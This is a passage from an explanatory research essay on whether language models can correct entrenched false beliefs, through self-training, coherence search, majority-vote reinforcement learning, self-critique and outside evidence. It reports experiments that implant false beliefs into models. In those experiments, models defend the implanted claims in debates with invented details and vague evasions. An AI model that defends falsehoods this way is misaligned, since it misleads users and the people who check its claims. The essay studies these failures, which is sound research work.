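seed true: 0.6 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.024

seed false: 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.256

The procedure rejects the seed, although the model rated it more likely true than false, and trains on the sentence about 350°F instead. If the error is entrenched, however, the model's ratings of the neighbouring sentences agree with it. With ratings of 0.95 for the seed, 0.9 for the implication and 0.1 for the contradiction, the products are about 0.77 for the seed being true and 0.04 for it being false. The model then trains on the error and its consequences, which may entrench it further.

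The rules also constrain every neighbour of a seed if the seed is true but none if it is false, so each doubtful implication counts against the seed and nothing can count in its favour. Six implications that the model rates at 0.4 are enough to reject a seed rated at 0.9. A model that judges consequences poorly could therefore lose true beliefs, and adding more implications would not help.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of short true and false claims about people, places and things. The original model labelled 71.7% of the claims correctly when prompted with examples. After training on 586 statements that it had written and assessed, it averaged 83.5% over three runs. Without the consistency check, accuracy was 77.5%, which suggests that the model needed the check as well as the extra text. However, training on the most probable seeds alone, with no implications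 or contradictions, gave 80.0%, and the gap between this and the full method was within the variation between runs. Some of the improvement may come from practice at labelling claims.

A separate test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as the claims that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The prompted model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs, and the trained model did so in 19.2%. Training also raised the share of pairs with both labels correct from 36.8% to 49.6%.

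The paper also proves that a simplified version has to help under two conditions. Each seed is now a question with the model's own answer, from which the model generates one further question and answer. Nothing checks for consistency, and training continues until the model reproduces the generated data. Take a question q that the model currently answers correctly with probability p. Proposition 1 assumes that

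1. whenever q arises from a seed question, the model's answer to the seed question is right with probability at least p*;
2. when the prompt contains a seed question with its right answer, the model answers q correctly with an average probability of at least p / p*.

The generated answers to q are then right with probability at least p* × (p / p*) = p, and with a higher probability if either condition is exceeded. For p = 0.1 and neighbouring answers that are right 80% of the time, the second condition is met if a correct neighbour raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 12.5%, which seems easy. But if the error has spread and the neighbouring answers are right only 10% of the time, a correct neighbour would have to guarantee the right answer, and below 10% no model can meet the condition.

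The theorem and the CREAK result therefore both concern errors scattered among mostly correct beliefs. CREAK isn't a collection of claims that the model firmly gets wrong, and an average over its claims doesn't show whether the corrected ones were firmly held or close to guesses. Near-guesses probably account for much of the rise, since a model usually has more to gain on claims where its probabilities are near 0.5, but confirming this would require measuring the model's credences before and after training.

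The method had larger effects when the seed claims came from outside the model. Akyürek and colleagues gave the model ten false claims to adopt, fixed their truth value at 1, and had it write out what each claim implied when combined with related facts. The model then answered 41.7% of multi-step questions in line with the new claims, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the claims alone. With 1,000 claims, the figures were 12.3% and 4.1%. An operator had decided which claims were true, and the model only worked out their consequences. The division of work is similar in SEAL, where a model writes its own training data from a passage it is given.

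### Coherence across a whole dataset

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) extends the search for agreement from one seed's neighbours to a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled items, such as a question with a proposed answer, and look for the set of true and false labels that maximises

U = α × Σ log p(label of item i | all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

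The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The second penalises simple inconsistencies, such as labelling two different answers to one question as true. Without this penalty, the search may end up giving every item the same label, which is perfectly predictable. The constant α sets the balance between the terms.

The search begins with a handful of items, typically eight, labelled at random. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally even if it falls, less often as the search goes on. The experimenters then fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels. They compared the results with training on other labels:

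| Task | Model | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K: is this maths solution right? | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 65.2% |

TruthfulQA matters most here because its questions invite common misconceptions, which training text repeats. Prompted without examples, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on these tasks. Yet labels derived from the 70-billion-parameter model's own predictions brought its score within about a point of what it reached when trained on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels, and one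 of them replicated it independently with different code and another model. They could not rule out that Llama's pretraining data contained the benchmarks, because they could not inspect it.

The most likely explanation is that the pretrained model could already distinguish the misconceptions from the truths. Its training text included both people repeating the errors and people correcting them, and the search for labels that all follow one principle led it to sort by truth. So an error can be common in the training text without being entrenched in the model. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work on an error that the model doesn't identify as false in any context.

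Another test by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM would not correct an entrenched belief. Models did worse with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors that remain in those labels also fit that understanding, and an entrenched belief would be among them. ICM also fails when the model has no way to tell which concept the developer wants. When the "better" poem was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

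Truth may not be the most prominent pattern in a dataset either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested similar prompting and probing methods on datasets with a feature more conspicuous than truth. That feature misled every method, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The paper warns that results on tidier datasets may have been too optimistic. How often people repeat a claim could well be another feature that misleads these methods.

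A theory of why these methods work at all comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

which is the log of their joint probability. The most coherent set can differ from the set of most popular answers. In their example, the chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is 0.30. The chance of mustard on burgers is 0.35, but people who use mustard divide evenly between ketchup and other sauces for their fries, so each of those combinations has a probability of only 0.175. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair, though it isn't the favourite for either food. A search for coherence can therefore overturn a majority, provided that the minority answer fits better with everything else.

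Qiu and colleagues address the objection that the search might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model already provides the supervision, because most such belief systems conflict with what it learned from its training data and so score poorly. This is plausible for a fringe theory, but less so for an entrenched error, which the training data widely supports. They leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out the right answer. They also note that people have historically exposed false ideologies through conflict with new observations, which are outside evidence.

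Another experiment tested whether coherence could be used to filter out false solutions. GPT-5 wrote solutions to hard maths problems, with instructions to make some of them wrong but convincing, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The small model rated the deceptive solutions higher when it judged each one by itself, but the honest ones did better when the score measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. However, GPT-5 made these errors on instruction, and no model had been trained to believe them. An error that a model actually believes might fit better with its other answers than an invented one.

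Coherence improved answers up to a point. A one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly rewrote its solutions to 100 school maths problems, using its other current solutions as examples in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Runs peaked at an average of 45.9% along the way, but a developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop. The improvement shows what better training data could look like. Because the procedure didn't change the weights, the results don't show how far training on that data would change the model.

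### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on its own majority vote. The model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that every reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement, including this one, sharpens the model's initial preferences. This helps when the model's confident answers tend to be right, but fails badly when they are wrong.

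In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method of this type. The timing of the collapse depended more on what the model already knew than on how they tuned the training. They avoided collapse by using small datasets, even ones where the initial majority answer was wrong on every question, and training on these wrong answers could still improve reasoning. That is less relevant to factual beliefs. Better reasoning can help a model solve a maths problem from the problem itself, but it may do little to correct a false belief about a baking temperature if the model's premises are wrong too.

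*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding the majority answer reinforces errors when the majority is wrong. The wrong answer becomes more common and gets a larger share of the next vote, until the right answer hardly appears and the model is harder to correct. The majority was wrong more often on harder benchmarks. To address this, the paper proposes weighting votes by the results of checks with tools, a form of outside evidence.

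*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own majority answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and those answers were almost always wrong. The share of its most common answer rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. On another set of problems, raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 made training more stable, but more votes only identify the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not it is right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating a wrong label as a fixed fault, when the damage develops during training.

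Abstaining is one remedy that needs no outside evidence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) starts from a quirk of a common training method, which rescales rewards within each group of responses. If a fraction f of the responses earns the reward, each of them gets a weight of

√((1 − f) / f)

The weight is 3 when only 10% of responses agree with the winning answer and 0.33 when 90% do, so each response has the most effect when agreement is weakest. The proposal is to reward an answer only when the votes are concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the others. This protects an unsure model from turning a guess into a belief, but it doesn't protect against an entrenched error, because an answer of 450°F that appears in 90% of responses easily passes the test.

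### Losing the minority answer

Repeated self-training can remove a right answer even without a vote or a filter. Suppose each round samples 15 answers to the cake question and trains the model until its answers match the sample's proportions. If 350°F starts at 10% of the model's answers, it has a 21% chance of not appearing in the first sample. In this simplified picture, it can then never return, because the model no longer produces it. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

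The average over many such runs stays at 10%, consistent with the zero-gradient argument, but the individual runs diverge until each has only one answer left, which is the right one in one run out of ten. The speed depends on the sample size n. If q is the current share of 350°F, the expected value of q(1 − q), which measures how much variety remains, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. This expected value halves in about 10 rounds with 15 samples and in about 690 rounds with 1,000 samples. A real model shares weights between questions and rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

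The standard reply is that developers can prevent the loss by keeping some real data in every round. The same arithmetic supports this. If a fifth of each round's data is human-written text in which 350°F has a share of r, then

expected share next round = 0.8 × current share + 0.2 × r

An answer that drops out of the sample comes back with the human text, and over time the average share settles at r.

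Real data does not correct the error by itself, though. If the human text is the original pretraining data and only 10% of it supports 350°F, the average will settle at 10%, so the right answer will not disappear but will remain in the minority. To raise the average, a developer would have to add text in which 350°F is more common, which would be outside evidence.

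## Using model-written critiques to correct a belief

When a model repeats a mistake, its training data often also contains corrections of that mistake, so asking the model to criticise its own answer might bring out the correction. Developers can have a model criticise and revise its answer within one conversation, have a second model write the critique, or train a model on critiques and revised answers. Only training changes the model's weights, but if criticism rarely exposes an error in conversation, it will rarely produce training data that corrects it.

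### Revising an answer within one conversation

In the simplest procedure, a developer shows the model its own answer, asks what is wrong with it, and then asks for a better one. Early reports were favourable, but in 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Critics also noted that some of the earlier gains had depended on using the correct answers, for instance to decide when to stop revising.

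More recent models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. Results were weaker on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The model changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about one in eight of its wrong answers, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Two other models improved significantly, by about seven percentage points.

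A question about baking temperature is more like the exam than the puzzles, because nothing in the question shows that 450°F is wrong. The model can only compare the answer with its other beliefs.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often re-examine their answers unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of these models on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to mark each point where a response reached an answer, and found that over 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, while usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 2% figure doesn't show what share of errors the models missed, though, because many of the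 first answers were right and needed no correction.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had models answer each question immediately, then again after full reasoning, and looked separately at the questions the models first got wrong. Qwen3-8B repeated its wrong answer in 26% of these cases on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and in 62% on MuSR, a set of puzzles based on long stories. A model with 80 billion parameters had similar rates, 32% and 59%. Reasoning therefore changed most of both models' wrong answers to knowledge questions, though not always to the right one.

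*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but more deeply held errors. Its evidence is that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a set of maths problems, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. However, the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right, so its rate is based on about five corrections out of about 30 errors.

### Taking back an answer the model knows is wrong

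Models sometimes fail to correct errors they could recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which a model corrects an error in text from a user but leaves the same error in its own output. The blind-spot rate, which compares the two cases, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. These models apparently knew enough to correct the errors but did not start checking.

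Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied the same failure with factual questions. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they started a separate conversation and asked it where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies in separate conversations contradicted it. They then showed the model its original question and answer, let it continue writing, and counted how often it took the answer back. In a second set of questions, they gave the model the name of a celebrity's less famous parent and asked it to name the celebrity.

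| Model | Wrong answers retracted (Wikidata questions) | Retractions that were justified | Wrong answers retracted (celebrity questions) | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | 84.5% | 78.2% | 90.3% | 89.9% |

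To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, then applied them to the models' activations at the end of each answer. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly here, but were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. So when answering, a model often represented its wrong answer as true, even though it gave the contrary facts when asked separately. Such an error is not an entrenched belief, since the model gives the claim in one context and contradicts it in another.

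They then tested whether this internal judgement causes retraction. They took the average activation after right answers and subtracted the average after wrong ones, which gives a direction v in the model's activations. At the last token of an answer they changed the activation h to

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. Subtracting v made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, and adding it reduced retractions almost to zero. The direction does control retraction, but pushing a model towards doubt did not help it tell good answers from bad. In one version of the test with Llama, only about half of the retractions were justified.

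Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. On the Wikidata questions, Llama stopped there 74% of the time, before it could mention a conflicting birthplace. Subtracting v cut this to under 1%. Just adding the word "is" after the name raised the share of wrong answers Llama retracted from 26% to 57%, but it made no difference on the celebrity questions.

Fine-tuning worked much better, as the last row of the table shows. Yang and Jia trained Llama on its own answers, each followed by a statement that it was or wasn't correct. The original probes then tracked correctness more closely, which suggests that training improved the model's judgement as well as its wording. However, the trained model also took back more right answers on the Wikidata questions. If about half of the test answers were right, as the other figures suggest, it took back about 24% of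 its right answers, compared with 3% before.

This training needs a label for each answer. For errors of this kind, a developer could probably get the labels from the model's replies to the separate questions. That wouldn't work for an entrenched belief that the temperature is 450°F, because the model would give the same answer when asked separately. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often retract answers.

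### Scrutinising an implanted belief

An implanted belief is a harder test, since the model holds it in many contexts. When Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would weaken such beliefs in Qwen3-32B, they used six false claims: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the model's cutoff. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking before the answer.
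- They gave instructions that called for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think aloud for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off reasoning that ran over and preventing the model from stopping early.

No method consistently lowered the belief rate for any class of claim. Longer reasoning was also largely ineffective when the model was given full accounts of both the true and false versions and had to choose between them.

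Slocum and colleagues checked which version of the facts a model with implanted false beliefs favoured at the start and end of its reasoning, and found that it switched in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one response about cakes, the model noted that 350°F, the correct temperature, is common advice, but after comparing it with 450°F, it settled on 450°F. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern without implanted beliefs. When a model's first step of reasoning is wrong, its final answer is usually wrong too.

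These results come from one model with 32 billion parameters. It began to repeat itself after about 1,200 tokens, which is early by the standards of reasoning models. More tokens would help only if the model used them to generate new objections.

### Why a critic that shares the belief cannot filter it out

If a critic model shares the error, using its critiques to filter training data favours the error and makes the right answer rarer. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F will approve a recipe that gives that temperature and may warn that a 350°F recipe will leave the middle raw. Requiring the model to write out its reasons does not help, because it draws on the same related beliefs about ovens and browning.

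How readily a model objects to an answer depends on whether it already believes that answer. In an experiment from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that saw its own earlier, correct answer changed it 8.8% of the time. When the experimenters secretly replaced that answer with a wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. This suggests that a model can criticize an error well if it does not already believe it.

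A language model can judge its own conclusions very badly. Shen and Yao gave Qwen3-8B two of its own answers to the same question, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end. They removed the labels and balanced the order. The model chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. It was almost completely confident in its wrong choices.

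Shen and Yao also give a formula for when a vote among several answers will favour the truth:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the average share of right votes, and κ is the fraction of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. More votes make the right answer more likely to win if Δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Sampling the same model again changes neither p nor κ, so for a model that gives the correct answer, 350°F, 10% of the time and 450°F otherwise, Δ stays at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

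Suppose the developer adds other models and p rises to 0.4. If the wrong votes divide evenly between 450°F and 375°F, κ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the correct answer should win a large enough vote. If all the wrong votes are still for 450°F, Δ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the error should win. Other models therefore help to the extent that they don't share the error. This matters for interpreting experiments with implanted beliefs, because no other model was trained on the invented documents and almost any of them could identify the falsehood. If a misconception is common on the web, every model on the panel may have learned it.

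### Criticism from a second model

Shen and Yao tested a panel of this kind. On about 17% of questions, the answer partway through a model's reasoning differed from its final answer. Three other models then answered the question without seeing either answer, and their votes decided the answer. Accuracy improved in 12 of 14 comparisons. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B rose from 59% to 66%. In a related method, the small model read other models' answers and chose between them itself, but it reached only 60.7%, losing most of the advantage of outside opinions.

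Some of the improvement may come from using stronger models, since one of the three had 70 billion parameters. The procedure would also often miss an entrenched belief. A model that answers 450°F at the start, middle and end of its reasoning shows no disagreement, so the procedure never consults the panel.

A critic can also argue with the model directly. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, models with implanted beliefs usually kept them through all four turns, except for some of the egregious claims. They often tried to convince the critic with invented details from their training documents. In a separate test, the experimenters named real facts that were incompatible with the implanted claim. The models often replied vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding, and went on accepting both the facts and the claim. Pointing out a contradiction doesn't show which claim is false, and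 the training documents had given the false one a great deal of support.

In other experiments, by contrast, models seemed to abandon their beliefs very easily. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tried to persuade six models over several turns to accept false claims about general facts, medicine and social groups. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of changes in position came after the first persuasive message. Models gave in sooner when they were asked to state their confidence. Fine-tuning against persuasion raised robustness to 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35.7% to 79.3% for Mistral 7B, but Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

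The two sets of results are compatible. Huang and colleagues measured a model's statements within a conversation, with its weights unchanged. A concession may show only that the model defers to whoever is speaking. Training on such conversations would change the weights, but it would teach the model whatever the persuader had argued. A model trained to resist persuasion, on the other hand, may also learn to resist someone who is right.

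### Training on critiques and revisions

The best-known method for turning critiques into training data is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make models less harmful. A model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer against a written principle, such as not helping with crimes, and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune the model on the final answers. In a later stage, the model compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and reinforcement learning rewards the kind of answer it prefers.

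In Constitutional AI, people write the principles that determine the direction of change, but they do not label individual answers for harmfulness. They also supplied the helpfulness ratings that Anthropic used. The method suits questions of conduct because a principle can describe what counts as a fault. An instruction to be accurate does not help in the same way with the baking temperature, because the model would judge accuracy by its existing belief. The critiques themselves may not matter much. Anthropic found that many were inaccurate or overstated, and that larger models produced equally harmless revisions without writing a critique first.

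SCoRe, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train self-correction. The model makes two attempts at a maths or programming problem and is rewarded for correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own corrections had worked poorly, partly because models learned to leave their first attempt almost unchanged. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus when the second attempt fixes an error in the first. The trained model needs no feedback when it corrects itself, but assigning rewards during training requires an answer key or program tests. ReVISE, a successor from 2025, trains a model to verify its own output, and its developers found conditions in which refinement made the output worse.

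Reasoning models are also typically trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Kang and colleagues examined what a model learns from text in which another model re-examines its work. They took responses that reached the right answer at least six times, cut them off after the first, second and later answers, and fine-tuned two smaller models on equal amounts of each kind. Models trained on responses with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on responses with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for the other 0.3.

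A developer trying to revise a model's belief wants its first answer to improve. But Kang and colleagues used an answer key to select the responses, and they studied mathematics, where working through problems repeatedly can teach a method. A model that rechecks a false belief about ovens may only produce more text supporting it.

Even selecting training samples with an answer key does not guarantee an improvement. Shen and Yao trained Qwen3-4B on its own samples that had reached the right answer. Its accuracy fell slightly on five of the six benchmarks they reported and rose only on MuSR, from 63.5% to 66.5%. One possible reason is that a model can produce correct samples only for questions it already sometimes answers correctly, so the training data contains none for its most entrenched errors.

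Selecting responses by their final answer can also let errors into the training text. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning about school maths problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases without correcting the mistake in their visible reasoning. They explicitly corrected it less than 6% of the time. A developer who checked only final answers would keep the responses that were right despite an uncorrected mistake, and training on their full text would mean training on the mistake too.

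Critique fine-tuning, which Wang, Yue and Chen introduced in 2025, trains a model to write critiques. The model receives a question and a possibly flawed solution, and learns to assess that solution instead of copying a correct one. GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques used for training, and the trained models did better on maths tests than models trained on solutions. The method needs no human label for each critique, but another model's judgement determines what the trained model learns to treat as correct, so if GPT-4o shared the trained model's error, its critiques would reinforce that error.

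### Suppressing the beliefs behind wrong answers

The method that Niwa and colleagues used to suppress false beliefs depends on how the model fills in the fact that links a question to an answer. An ordinary search would fill the gap with text that follows naturally from the question but may not lead to the answer. Theirs scores each possible next token by

λ log P(token | question, text so far) + (1 − λ) log P(answer | question, text so far, token)

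and λ falls as the sentence grows. The search therefore begins with what the model would naturally write and gives increasing weight to whether the finished sentence makes the answer likely.

When asked which of four animals has the best camouflage in the Sahara, one model chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. The search produced the statement that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. Training acted on both the answers and the statements behind them.

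Training on the beliefs as well as the answers improved accuracy on unseen questions. On HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, training the OLMo model on right and wrong answers alone fixed 92.6% of its errors on the training questions but lowered its accuracy on unseen questions from 42.9% to 39.6%. Adding the beliefs fixed fewer of the training errors, 86.6%, but raised accuracy on unseen questions to 46.2%. Across three models and three datasets, the method raised this accuracy by 2.0 to 4.2 points over the original models. Niwa and colleagues also report a larger gain of 9.6 points, but they measured it against a model trained on answers alone, which had become worse than the original.

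The statements may not be the beliefs that caused the errors. The search looks for text that makes a given answer likely, so it could produce a justification that played no part in the model's original answer. Only 20 to 30% of the wording overlapped with the pretraining data, which Niwa and colleagues take as a sign that the model had formed the beliefs itself, but newly invented justifications would also overlap little. They did not have people assess the statements. Better results on unseen questions suggest that the training changed something useful, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the model stopped believing any particular claim.

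The method still needs outside labels, the dataset's answers, to choose which statements to suppress. If a developer used the model's own most common answers instead, a model with an entrenched belief in 450°F would treat the reasons for 350°F as spurious and suppress them. The choice of training questions also favoured the method. Niwa and colleagues used only questions that, like their answers, appeared in the pretraining data, so the models had already read the right answers they were learning to prefer.

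## Giving the model outside evidence and letting it write the training data

Suppose a baker makes a cake at 350°F and it comes out well. This result is likely if 350°F is the right temperature and unlikely if 450°F is, regardless of what the model believes. A developer can put such evidence in the model's prompt, train the model on a document that reports the evidence, have it rewrite that document as training data, or reward its answers when they pass a test.

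### What new evidence adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence E should change the odds of a claim H:

odds of H after E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a good cake has a probability of 80% when 350°F is right and 20% when 450°F is right, the ratio is 4. A model that gives 350°F a probability of 10% starts with odds of 1/9, and two baking tests should change its belief as follows:

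after one test: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or 31%

after two tests: 4/9 × 4 = 16/9, or 64%

The second step is legitimate because the second cake is a new observation. If 350°F is right, that cake has an 80% chance of coming out well regardless of how the first one did. Filtering a model's answers twice can produce the same figures, but it counts the same evidence twice.

This assumes that the tests are independent. In general, the second ratio has to allow for the first result:

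P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)

If the second report is only a copy of the first on another website, its content would be the same whichever temperature is right, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 31%. If there is a 50% chance that the second report is a copy, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.5, and the probability should rise to 40%.

Enough evidence can also overcome a more entrenched error. A model that gives 350°F a probability of 1% should reach 39% after three independent tests and 72% after four.

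But training does not apply this rule. Ten passes over one report, or ten paraphrases of it, will usually change a model more than a single pass, even though they contain only one piece of evidence. A developer therefore has to work out how far the evidence should shift the model's credence, then measure that credence after training.

### Evidence in the prompt

Early studies of what models do when a prompt contradicts their stored knowledge seemed to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, and models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting a contrary answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of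 evidence matters too. When a 2022 study supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave their stored answer less than 3.6% of the time.

A model may follow its prompt without weighing the evidence in it. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible claims that conflicted with that knowledge. A model that follows its prompt this closely would accept a false correction about as readily as a true one.

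Models are also worse at reasoning from a claim that contradicts what they learned in training than from one that adds to it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested both. When the prompt added new information, models reasoned correctly 60 to 75% of the time, and fine-tuning on the task raised this to about 90%. When the prompt contradicted their training, their answers alternated between the prompt's version and the learned one. Accuracy was close to the 50% baseline, and fine-tuning barely improved it.

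It is hard to predict or control whether a model will follow its prompt or its memory from training. Developers had used a fact's popularity to decide when to look things up, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that popularity is not the best predictor of whether a model will follow the prompt. Some researchers have looked for the cause in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Certain heads seemed to draw on the prompt and others on memory, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not make a model reliably more open to evidence.

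*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks that don't depend on a model's stored knowledge. One is to diagnose a faulty circuit from instrument readings. In the other, the model sees triples of numbers, each marked as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and after each triple it lists the candidate rules that are still possible. If (3, 8, 1) fits, the rule can't be that the numbers ascend, but it could be that they add up to more than 10. Later, the experimenters correct an earlier mark, and the model has to restore any rules it had wrongly eliminated. A program computes the correct list at every turn.

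The experimenters ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if the model went wrong in any run. By this measure, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update properly after a correction in 60% of the rule problems and 63% of the circuit problems. Failures became more common as the gap between the flawed evidence and its correction grew. Instructing the model to keep track of the valid evidence and reconsider every hypothesis did not reduce the failure rates, which rose slightly to 69% and 64%. Irrelevant remarks, especially appeals to authority, also easily distracted the model. It sometimes left the right hypothesis off its list but ranked it first when asked for a ranking.

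Training can improve this skill. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each recommendation, the model learns which flight the user preferred and can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. An ideal assistant would apply Bayes' rule in every round:

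belief after round i ∝ P(choice in round i | preferences) × belief after round i − 1

Each round's conclusion becomes the starting point for the next. One version of Gemma 2 9B, the Bayesian version, was trained on this ideal assistant's recommendations, and another was trained on the user's actual choices. The Bayesian version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the other version 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Training on the recommendations may have worked better because the user's choice often depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, whereas the recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian one.

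Both experiments used evidence about a puzzle or a user, and the models had no entrenched beliefs about either. The effect of any evidence lasts beyond the prompt only if a developer also trains the model on it.

### Training on the document itself

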